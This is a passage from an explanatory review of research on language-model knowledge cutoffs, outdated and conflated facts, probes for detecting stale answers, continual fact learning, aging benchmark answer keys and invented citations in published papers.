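"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" tests which date's version of a text a model knows best. It uses 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages, each as it stood every month from April 2016 to April 2023. It measures how well a model predicts the first 512 tokens of each version using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. A model trained on the March 2020 text of the page about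 Liverpool should predict that text better than the 2017 or 2022 versions.

For each month, Cheng and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of the measurements and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff. The low point is often shallow, so they treat the cutoff as a rough period rather than an exact date.

The method gave the expected result for models trained on the Pile, a public corpus that includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest for that month, regardless of model size. RedPajama, another open model, best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019, even though its corpus includes a copy from March 2023.

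Cheng and colleagues searched the RedPajama corpus for text that closely resembled the Wikipedia pages and assigned each match to the monthly version it most resembled. More than 80 percent of the matches were assigned to versions from before 2023.

One reason models repeat expired facts is that new web crawls contain old pages. Most corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit collects in repeated rounds. A crawl from 2023 contains many copies of Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016.

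The other cause is that deduplication, the removal of repeated text, misses many near-copies. The filter for C4, a corpus made from a single crawl, was meant to remove every three-sentence passage that occurred more than once. It still let through two documents that differed only in their spacing, and others that differed only in their citation numbers. An old version of a page can therefore enter a corpus several times, while the official recent copy usually enters once.

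A corpus can contain outdated copies of a site's pages even if it excludes the site itself. RefinedWeb, a corpus with web pages up to February 2023, excludes everything from wikipedia.org. A model trained only on RefinedWeb still best matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020, because other sites had copied its articles.

Repeating the preferred version helps. One set of Pile models, trained on a deduplicated corpus without the extra copies of Wikipedia, had an earlier effective cutoff and no sharp low point.

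### Cutoffs measured from answers

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions instead. They produced about 8,400 candidate questions from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025, then kept the 1,713 that nobody could reliably have answered before the reported event. One example is who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Another model grades each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looks for dates when the average score changes abruptly.

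The table gives some of their results from 2025. The third column contains the date each model gave when asked about its cutoff.

| Model | Developer's reported cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
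| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that intermediate drops like the one in February 2023 may correspond to separate phases of training. But more than a dozen of the models they tested, from nine developers, show a drop that month. Nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training phase at the same time, so the cause may be the questions themselves or web data they have in common.

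Refusals also affect the scores. Post-training can teach a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, even if its corpus covered some of those events. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 percent of the questions about events after its second drop. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32 percent of the questions about events after September 2023, although its average score had fallen from 0.72 to 0.19, so it often gave wrong answers instead of declining.

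Users may not notice an outdated fact when it is only part of the reasoning behind an answer. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers required action. The model's answer relied on older, less protective US standards. It left out that the European Union had made this level its limit in February 2024, and it included no warning that the information might be out of date.

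van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, estimated cutoffs from grammar. They gave models the words "In 1960 there", "In 2030 there" and so on, and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The first year in which the present and future forms are more probable than the past forms is the year that the model implicitly treats as the present.

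Across 13 models without post-training, the year a model treats as the present in its verb tenses differed from the end of its training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the date found by the perplexity method. That method finds the effective cutoff, which is the date of the text version a model matches best and does not estimate when the data ended, although van Adrichem and colleagues count the difference as an error. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has training data up to December 2023, uses verb tenses as if the present were 2022, and best matches the Wikipedia of May 2019. All three dates can be right because they describe different things.

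In the same study, the researchers also tested two versions of Olmo 2, whose training data ran to the end of 2023, on 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics or the latest winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. They asked about each fact in three ways. Before post-training, the models gave the current answer to 4 percent of the prompts, a real but older answer to 81 percent and an invented one to 15 percent. The frequency of older answers in the training data could explain much of this, because web pages have called one Olympics after another "the most recent", and each page was right when it was written.

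Training on example conversations made these models more cautious. After it, they declined to answer 54 percent of the questions, gave the current answer to 25 percent, invented an answer to 5 percent, and gave an older answer to the remaining 16 percent or so.

Many chatbots receive today's date in the system prompt, text that the developer places before the conversation, but a model can repeat this date without adjusting everything that depends on it. Van Adrichem and colleagues told a small Olmo 2 model, trained to use such a prompt, that it was some other year between 1900 and 2250. When asked for the year, the model gave the right one for 94.6 percent of the 351 target years, but its verb tenses moved to the right year for only 1.7 percent. Of nine newer models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, five did better with tenses and four did worse, and the best reached only 53 percent.

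### Newer facts that a model ranks second

A date can nevertheless bring out a newer fact. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied cases in which a model's weights contain both an old fact and its replacement. They call this parametric temporal conflict and define it with two conditions:

P(old | question) > P(new | question)

P(new | question with a date) ≫ P(old | question with a date)

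The model must rank the old answer higher for the plain question and the new answer higher once the question includes a suitable date. In practice, a case counted if the new answer was ahead at all.

Their test uses 8,746 changes of office between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database that records when people held a position. The positions are head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. The plain question has the form "Who is the head coach of this team?" and the dated one "As of 2021, who was the head coach of this team?", with a date from the newer holder's term. The researchers compared the average log-probability per token of the earlier and later holders' names instead of grading what the models wrote.

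The study tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights and no post-training. To exclude facts that a model had never learned, it kept a record only if the model gave the newer name an average probability of at least about 5 percent per token when the question included the date. This left 28 percent of the records for the smallest model and 66 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

Conflicts made up between 4.1 and 10.3 percent of the retained records. They were most common for heads of state, at 7 to 24 percent of those records depending on the model. The models shared few conflicts. Only six of the 1,287 records with a conflict in at least one model had one in all four, so nobody could use one model's list of conflicts to correct another.

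Adding a date before the question, as in "In 2021:", made the newer name more probable in 61 to 81 percent of the conflicts. An instruction to give the current fact did so in only 15 to 42 percent. This shows that the newer fact was in the weights and that a specific date works better than a general request.

However, the recovery rate mainly measures how well a second way of giving the date works, because Hossain and colleagues had selected these cases for the fact that a date changed the model's preference. The date also had to fall within the newer holder's term, and a user who needs the answer may not know those dates. When the models wrote freely, they often produced a definition or other text that named nobody, and no method reliably produced the newer name.

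The data also suggest that conflicts explain only a minority of the old answers. When the question had no date, each model preferred the earlier holder in 53 to 54 percent of the 8,746 records. Adding a date reversed that preference in 209 records for the smallest model and 642 for Llama 3.1 8B, roughly 4 and 14 percent of the cases where the model had preferred the earlier holder. In the rest, the preference didn't change, so the model had probably learned the newer fact weakly or not at all.

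"Newer" here means only the next person in the post, so the 53 to 54 percent is not an error rate. When a post changed hands in 2012, both names may be long out of date.

Hossain and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the network the date affects the answer. They ran a model on the dated question and saved its internal state at the last token in one layer. They then ran it on the plain question, swapped in the saved state at the same place, and checked which name scored higher. In the most effective layer of each model, this changed the answer in 72 to 85 percent of cases. These layers were all in the upper part of the network.

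Patching shows that the date has already influenced the choice of name by the time the model reaches those layers, but it gives less evidence of how the model makes that choice. For Llama 3.1 8B, patching was most effective at the last layer, where the state at the last token largely determines the next token anyway.

The researchers also averaged, across questions, the difference that a date makes to the model's internal state, and added this average to questions without a date. The newer name then ranked above the older one in 29 to 62 percent of the conflicts, compared with 18 to 31 percent for a random change of the same size. The date therefore has a partly consistent effect across questions, but writing the date in the prompt worked better on every model.

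Hossain and colleagues suspect that models give older facts over newer ones because the older facts appeared more often in the training data, which is the Eastmere explanation. They did not count the pages that stated each fact, so their study cannot confirm it.

### Predicting which answers are out of date

If software could recognise a conflict, it could add a date or look the answer up. Hossain and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to detect conflicts. Its AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen conflict gets a higher score than a randomly chosen question without one, so guessing would give 0.5. At its most permissive setting, the probe caught between 3 and 23 percent of the conflicts.

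Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, report much better results with a similar method. Their probe scored 0.80 to 0.93 on six chat models with up to 9 billion weights, using questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and owners of companies.

The two probes were meant to detect different things. Elbadry and colleagues label a fact as drifted if the correct answer changed between the model's cutoff and April 2026, when they copied the data from Wikidata. The newer answer need not be in the weights, and usually could not be, so their probe has to estimate whether a fact of this kind is likely to have changed since training. The probe for conflicts has to detect that two names are present and that the wrong one ranks higher.

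The Eastmere example shows how different conflict and drift are. Suppose a model whose data ends in 2024 answers "Brandt" when asked who is mayor. This is a conflict if adding a date to the question would make the model answer "Reil". It isn't drift, because Reil was mayor at the cutoff and still is. If Reil loses the next election, the question becomes a case of drift, but there is no conflict between Reil and the successor because the model has never encountered the successor. Elbadry and colleagues call an answer like "Brandt" an anachronism, and their probe gave anachronisms lower scores than outdated answers about facts that had drifted. A good drift detector would therefore tend to miss the errors that Hossain and colleagues were looking for.

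Other differences between the experiments may explain some of the gap. The conflict study used models without post-training, read their state before they answered, and had only 123 to 399 conflicts per model to train on. The drift study used chat models and read their state as they began to answer.

A drift probe might simply learn which positions change hands often. Elbadry and colleagues compared it with a formula that uses no information from inside the model:

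score = 1 − exp(−ρ × years since the cutoff)

where ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff. For a post that changed hands every four years, ρ is 0.25, and two years after the cutoff the score is 0.39. The formula reached 0.709 and the probe 0.905 on the same questions, so the probe uses more than the rate of change. It did worse on facts that training data rarely mentions together with a date.

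In another test, two models with different cutoffs received the same questions about positions whose holders had changed between those cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score in at least 97.5 percent of comparisons. Each model had its own probe, trained using that model's cutoff, so part of this difference may come from the probes.

Methods that measure uncertainty did hardly better than guessing, with average scores between 0.49 and 0.56, so abstaining when unsure is a weak defence against outdated answers. However, outdated answers do differ from invented ones inside the model. A second probe, trained only on wrong answers about facts that had changed, distinguished former office-holders from names that appeared nowhere in the records, with scores of 0.89 to 0.99.

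Elbadry and colleagues then simulated a system that can check only a fifth of its answers against an outside source. Using the drift probe to choose which answers to check caught 63 percent of the outdated ones, compared with 49 percent using the simple formula and 45 percent using a measure of the model's uncertainty. Unlike the probe, the formula also works with closed models.

### Updating the weights

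Developers can also train a finished model further on new facts. The main risk is that new training damages what the model learned before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured this by teaching a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one version of the experiment, the model saw each fact as the same statement in two formats. In the other, it saw 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences.

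After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen, while the model trained on varied examples answered 46 percent. The original model answered 91 percent when the prompt contained the fact, though the grading was more lenient.

After training on repeated statements of a new fact, the model could often recite the fact but not apply it, for example to say whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. Counting answers that only recited the fact as correct raised the model's score by 26 to 28 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points after varied training.

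When the researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more, how well it retained the first depended mainly on how they taught the later ones. The model correctly answered 8 to 9 percent of questions about the first fact if the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44 to 48 percent if they came as varied examples. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference.

The model also retained traces of facts it could no longer recall. In 54 cases, it had learned a fact from repeated statements but later failed every question about it. In the median case, the statement of that fact still kept 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. A fact can evidently remain in the weights when it no longer appears in any answer, much as the newer names do in a temporal conflict.

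Training on a large new mix of documents can update a model more broadly than adding facts one at a time, which developers do not normally do. Olmo 2 had a second stage of pretraining on a smaller, better selection of text. In the 1-billion-weight version, this moved the year implied by the model's verb tenses from 2021 to 2023. But the effects of the earlier training remain in the weights. *LLMs as Repositories of Factual Knowledge* (2025), which tested 24 models on facts that change over time, suggests that training on successive snapshots of the world may itself make answers inconsistent.

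Knowledge editing is more targeted. It directly changes a small set of weights so that a particular prompt leads to a new answer. Van Adrichem and colleagues used one editing method to change the year Olmo 2 gives when asked. It worked for all eight target years, but the year implied by the model's verb tenses stayed between 2020 and 2023. A second method, aimed at the tenses, brought the implied year to within six years of every target but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

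An edit can correct the answer to one question without changing related knowledge. If an editor made "Reil" follow "The mayor of Eastmere is", the model might still mention Brandt when asked who opened the town's new library last month. An editor also has to know which facts have expired before correcting them. These edits leave no record of where the new information came from. Hossain and colleagues warn that altering a model's internal states to correct an outdated fact could equally well install a false one without leaving a trace.

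### Benchmarks with outdated answer keys

Tests of factual accuracy go out of date too. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five popular benchmarks for such errors. They selected questions whose answers can change, searched the web for the current answers and compared these with the benchmarks' official answers as of July 2025.

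| Benchmark | Released | Outdated share of questions that can change |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% |

The figures are uncertain. When the researchers checked a sample of 105 answers from their search system, about 90 percent correctly reflected the evidence it had found. The BoolQ result is especially doubtful because all of its questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guesses would disagree with the answer key only about half the time.

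Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the answer key was outdated. Across eight models, this happened on 8 to 24 percent of the questions whose answers can change. The highest figure, for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, would mean that the model gave the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated key. But GPT-4o-mini also extracted the "current" answers from the search results, so its own answers may have matched them more often than they should have.

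When a test's answer key is out of date, models with newer knowledge lose points and models that repeat the old answer gain them, though the size of this bias is less clear. Developers who use such scores to choose between models or training methods may then prefer the more outdated one.

BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and many of the passages are also old. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the official answers, but when given the passage it agreed with the official answers 12.2 points more often.

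## Why models mix up sources and entities

Source conflation happens in at least four ways. A model may merge people or places that share a name, as when it gives Tomas Reil's Eastmere the harbour of the other Eastmere. It may also replace a rare fact with a more common one that resembles it, drop or change who said something, or assemble a reference from parts of real publications.

### People who share a name

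Wikipedia has pages on two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) gave Meta's open model Llama-2-13b-chat passages from Wikipedia and asked it for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model described a single man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Each sentence has support on some Wikipedia page, but the biography is false because the two dates belong to different men.

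FActScore, a widely used measure of factual accuracy, nevertheless gives this biography 100 percent. It breaks a text y into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and checks every one against a knowledge source C, such as Wikipedia:

FActScore(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that C supports) / (number of atomic facts in y)

The method checks each fact on its own, so the swimmer's page can confirm the birth and the football page the death.

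Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first sorts the facts into groups. Two facts go into the same group if a reader with no other knowledge might take them to be about the same person. For each group i, the method finds the real person who fits best and checks the facts only against that person's page, C_i:

D-FActScore(y) = Σ_i (number of facts in group i that C_i supports) / (number of atomic facts in y)

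Suppose an account of Reil's Eastmere contains five facts. Four are true of his town, but the fifth, that it has a harbour, is true only of the other Eastmere. The account would score 5/5 on FActScore and 4/5 on D-FActScore.

Even the stricter score, D-FActScore, is lenient. A biography that mixes two people in equal parts describes someone who does not exist, but it still scores 50 percent because half of its facts are true of one of them. In one of Chiang and Lee's examples, a model wrote about the historian John Hemming but added a school and a physics degree that belonged to two other men of that name. That biography scored 100 percent on FActScore and 71 percent on D-FActScore.

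To test models more widely, Chiang and Lee picked 500 ambiguous names at random from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. For each name, software retrieved five short passages, and the models wrote a biography from them. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People the text seems to describe | People the facts came from |
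|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2, 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Each of Llama's biographies combined details from 1.7 people on average but read as if it described one. ChatGPT usually distinguished people with the same name and gave each a separate biography. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore because it copied more sentences straight from the passages, but Tulu was better at keeping people separate.

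Increasing Llama 2's size from 13 billion to 70 billion weights raised its D-FActScore only from 86.0 to 86.4 percent when software scored the results for all 500 names. When the passages covered several people but a model wrote about only one, it chose the most famous, judged by Wikipedia page views, only about half the time.

These models date from 2023, and newer ones may well do better, as ChatGPT already did. But they were also given passages with titles such as "Dick Hanley (swimmer)", which help distinguish the two men. A closed-book model has only the name in the question, which both men share.

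Many questions require facts from several documents about the same person, so keeping every document separate would not solve the problem. *EpiK-Eval* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark for joining facts across training documents, compared models trained on whole invented stories with models trained on the same stories split into separate documents. The models trained on split stories did much worse on questions that required several parts of a story. A model can therefore fail to join related facts, in addition to wrongly joining unrelated ones.

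### Common facts that displace rarer ones

Facts about different people can also interfere with each other if they share most of their wording. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that answered "Kim Jong Un" when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The model responded to "North Korea" and effectively ignored "singer", an effect they call knowledge overshadowing.

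Their definition uses two sets of true statements that share the tokens X. In the more common set, m statements add the distinctive tokens a and lead to answer A. In the rarer set, n statements add the distinctive tokens b and lead to answer B. Overshadowing occurs when the model answers A to a prompt that contains X and b.

Zhang and colleagues measure it with the relative hallucination rate:

R = p(A | X with b) / p(A | X with a)

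R is how often the model gives the common answer when that answer is wrong, divided by how often it gives the common answer when that answer is right. If a model answers A to 90 percent of the common prompts, where A is right, and to 45 percent of the rare ones, where A is wrong, R is 0.5.

A model that matched the corpus's counts exactly would never make this error. In the training data, X with b always leads to B, so the model would give B a probability of 100 percent, even if B were rare. The error appears when the model behaves as if b were missing. If the common statements outnumber the rare ones by ten to one, the counts for X alone give A a probability of 10/11, or 91 percent.

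The same description could fit some outdated answers. In the question "Who was the mayor of Eastmere in 2024?", the year is the only distinctive part, and a model that gives it too little weight will answer "Brandt".

Zhang and colleagues related R to three quantities:

- relative popularity, P = m/n
- relative length, L = (tokens in X + tokens in b) / (tokens in b)
- model size, S, the number of weights

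For "A famous singer in North Korea is", they count one distinctive token, "singer", and six shared ones, so L is 7. They then trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens. This let them set P and L exactly and rule out false training data as a cause. They varied P from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100 and model size from 160 million to 13 billion weights, changing one quantity at a time. In each case R followed a log-linear relation:

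R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The Greek letters and the terms with a subscript c are constants fitted to the results. Under this relation, raising P from 2 to 10 increases R by as much as raising P from 10 to 50. The relation can hold only within a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit and a probability cannot exceed 1.

The researchers next trained existing models further on invented facts about things like places, times and logical order, written in ordinary English. The relations from the artificial data predicted the new hallucination rates with an average relative error of 8 percent. If the true rate were 50 percent, an error of that size would mean a prediction of about 46 or 54 percent.

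It is less clear how far these results apply to the much larger models behind current chatbots. Real data give some support for the effect of popularity. Zhang and colleagues also found that more frequent knowledge tended to overshadow less frequent knowledge in Olmo, whose training corpus is public. For larger models, they give only single examples. GPT-4o correctly put the chance that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box was alive at zero when the question was short, but at 50 percent when a longer description of the box surrounded the word "dead". DeepSeek-V3 wrongly named Kaplan, known for a paper on scaling laws, as an author of a different paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title.

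The finding on model size is the hardest to generalize. It comes from comparing models trained on the same small set of statements, whereas developers usually give larger models more data. R also measures only one kind of error, relative to how well the model recalls the common fact. A larger model could therefore have a higher R and still make fewer errors overall.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, called CoDA, that needs no further training. It hides words of the prompt one after another and compares the model's predictions with and without them. If hiding a word hardly changes the predictions, the model may be overlooking it. CoDA then uses contrastive decoding, which scores each candidate token y by how much the hidden word raises its probability:

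score(y) = log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt without the word)

Suppose a user asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning, and the model gives Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, a probability of 0.30 and a suitable African researcher 0.10. Without the word "African", the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.01. Adding "African" makes Bengio slightly less likely and the other researcher ten times as likely, so CoDA picks the other researcher. To keep out nonsense, it considers only tokens with at least one hundredth of the top token's probability.

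The researchers tested CoDA on two chat models with 7 billion parameters each. On NQ-Swap, where a passage contradicts what the model has memorised, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 8.5 to 26.8 percent. On a MemoTrap task that asks for a proverb with an unusual ending, it rose from 28.8 to 41.9 percent. On one part of the researchers' own overshadowing test, Mistral's accuracy rose from 21.6 to 49.5 percent. These are the largest gains on each dataset, and other MemoTrap tasks improved by only 5.5 to 9.2 points. Even with CoDA, both models got most of these questions wrong. CoDA also requires the model's probabilities, so users of closed models often cannot apply it.

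### Claims that lose their speaker

A document can report a claim without endorsing it. If a page quotes a rival of Mayor Reil as saying that Reil has wasted public money, and a model writes "Reil has wasted public money", the model has taken its words from the page but presented an accusation as fact.

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found this error in tools that journalists use to search documents. They collected 300 documents, mostly news articles and legal documents, on the legal dispute over banning TikTok in the United States. They put five questions, from broad to very specific, to ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from a user's documents. They gave each tool 10, 100 or 300 of the documents, except that ChatGPT could take no more than 100.

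Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40 percent for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 percent for NotebookLM. Few of the errors were invented names or numbers. More often, the tools added unsupported descriptions of a document, such as saying it was for a general audience, or stated someone's opinion as fact.

Hagar and colleagues call the second error attribution drift. In one case, a tool presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as an undisputed statement about TikTok's dangers. In others, a tool wrote that something "is seen as" a problem without saying who saw it that way. The researchers do not report how often attribution drift occurred, and one of them classified all the errors alone. The study covers one topic, with at most 15 answers per tool, so it shows that the error occurs in widely used products but provides little evidence of how often.

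These tools had the documents available when they answered. Keeping track of speakers is probably harder for closed-book models, because they must recall both the claim and who made it from training.

A model can also lose track of its own contribution to a conversation. Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for a person's ability to tell whether a memory comes from the outside world or from their own imagination. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a test of this ability for six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families, each with at least 12 billion weights.

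The test uses pairs of words. In half of the trials, the model receives both words and copies the second. In the other half, it receives only the first word and generates the second. In both cases, it then has to identify whether the second word was given or generated, so random guessing is right 50 percent of the time.

When asked immediately where a word had come from, all six models recognised every word they had made up. Their accuracy on words they had been given to copy ranged from 48 to 100 percent. Some scores were low partly because models sometimes wrote a different word instead of copying the one they were given, which left its source unclear. When they copied the word correctly, they usually identified its source too.

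In the second experiment, the models first worked through a series of 10 or 20 pairs and answered the questions about sources only afterwards. Accuracy fell, and the pattern reversed:

| | Words from outside | The model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76% | 38% |
| With feedback after each trial | 57% | 57% |

Most of the 76 percent score on outside words comes from a bias toward answering "from outside", rather than from good memory. A model that always gave that answer would score 100 percent on outside words and 0 percent on its own. Ranjan and colleagues separated this bias from the ability to tell the two kinds of words apart. They found that, without feedback, most models had almost no such ability. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, was a clear exception.

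Feedback removed the difference between the two kinds of word but did not raise overall accuracy. It also made copying errors more frequent, and the smallest Gemma model began to give the wrong source more often than the right one. In this experiment, the models' stated confidence did not depend on whether they were right, so it could not have helped a user find the errors.

In practice, a model could invent a detail early in a long conversation and later treat it as something the user said. But word pairs are a very simple test, and Ranjan and colleagues note that it may not predict how models handle retrieved documents or factual statements. The test also covers sources within a conversation, not documents from training.

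### References assembled from real parts

Conflation is especially easy to see in invented references, because anyone can check parts such as the authors, title, journal and year separately. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, uses the term "chimeric reference" for a reference whose parts are plausible and partly real but together describe a publication that does not exist.

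One example cites a 2024 conference paper by Zhang, Chen and Zhao on a method called REPE. REPE is real, but it comes from a paper with a different title, by six other people, at a different conference. Another example cites the Self-Refine paper with an invented list of authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. It gives the real paper's identifier, so a reader who follows the link finds a paper on the right subject and may not notice that the authors and title are wrong.

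In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) measured which parts of a reference models get wrong when writing from memory. They asked nine open models for references on 50 computer science topics and checked about 108,000 results, first against a publication database and then, in doubtful cases, with a web search. The table shows how often four of the models got each part right when asked for 15 references at once.

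| Model | Authors | Title | Year | Journal or conference | Whole reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.1% | 40.2% | 40.6% | 38.6% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.1% | 29.1% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 2.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.2% | 34.1% | 33.6% | 25.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen2.5 14B | 3.4% | 10.9% | 21.5% | 12.5% | 0.4% |

Author names were the least accurate part of the references in every model. Qwen2.5 32B got the title right in 40.2 percent of references but the authors right in only 13.1 percent, so at least 27 percent had a correct title and wrong authors. Long author lists may be part of the reason. A model that gets each name right 80 percent of the time would get a list of five names fully right only about a third of the time.

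Errors in different parts of a reference also seem to arise separately inside the model. Chen and colleagues trained a probe for each part to predict errors from the internal state of Qwen2.5 32B. Each probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on the part it was trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other parts, which is close to guessing. A signal that predicts errors in the author list therefore barely helps predict errors in the title, which suggests that the model does not recall a reference as a single unit.

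*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports similar patterns in another set of models, which combined real-sounding surnames from a field into author lists that match no paper and produced titles that closely paraphrase real ones. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, cites a 2023 experiment by Walters and Wilder in which invented references often paired real authors' names with fictitious titles.

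Naser also found that the share of invented references ranged from 11 to 57 percent across ten commercially available models, many of them small and cheap. These rates may be slightly too high, because 8 of 75 references that Naser's software had classified as invented turned out to be real. All ten models did worse when asked for recent work than for foundational work. *GhostCite* (2026) likewise found that the share of invented references rose from 28 percent for those dated 2000 to 99 percent for those dated 2025. The references that recurred most often were to famous papers, as one would expect if models memorise a whole reference only when the corpus repeats it many times.

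Some invented references have no recognisable real parts. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 invented references that the detection company GPTZero had found in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Ansari judged 66 to be complete inventions, 27 to be mixtures of real and false details, and 4 to be mainly cases of a real identifier attached to the wrong paper. The remaining three were two unfilled templates, one with "Firstname Lastname" as its author, and one plausible title.

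The share with real parts is probably higher than these figures. Ansari also gave each reference a second label, and marked 29 as having a real identifier that leads to a different paper. Many of those 29 were also labeled complete inventions, which by definition should contain nothing real. Ansari did all the classification alone. İlter found a larger share of mixtures, 9 out of 13, but in a much smaller sample.

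Web search helps but does not stop models from mixing up details. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for complete references. With search on, the models got 83.6 percent of the details right, but only 50.9 percent of the references were entirely correct. Some errors affected a single detail, while in other cases the authors, title and journal were all wrong together, as if the model had substituted a different paper.

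### Invented references in published papers

Researchers who use models to find literature sometimes copy such references into their papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often this happens by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers were preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and published biomedical articles from PubMed Central.

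Software searched two large databases for the title of each reference and found a match for 95.1 percent. A language model then removed items that were not academic publications, such as web pages, and corrected badly extracted titles. This left 1.54 percent without a match. The researchers searched for those on Google Scholar and counted the ones they could not find.

Some of the remaining references were real but obscure or badly formatted. Papers from before ChatGPT contained such references too, at a fairly stable rate. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the earlier rate as normal error and counted only the excess as invented. In August 2025, the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 1.91 percent on SSRN and 0.27 percent in PubMed Central.

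From these rates the researchers estimated that the four collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025. The data ended in August, so the estimate depends on the trend continuing until December. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where the researchers had checked only a 10 percent sample of papers.

The increase was larger in fields where the wording of papers suggested more use of language models, which supports the idea that the models caused it. But the method estimates only a total, so it cannot show that any particular reference is invented. Subtracting the earlier rate removes only errors that stayed constant. If some other problem made references harder to match after 2022, the method would count the extra unmatched references as invented.

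İlter's work shows how large such measurement errors can be. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17 percent of the references in 50 survey papers did not lead to a source. The software had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the words that followed. In November, İlter repeated the check with the papers' source files, withdrew the earlier figure and found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent. None of the 939 references flagged in the first version was invented. Zhao and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because they took most arXiv references from source files and subtracted a baseline.

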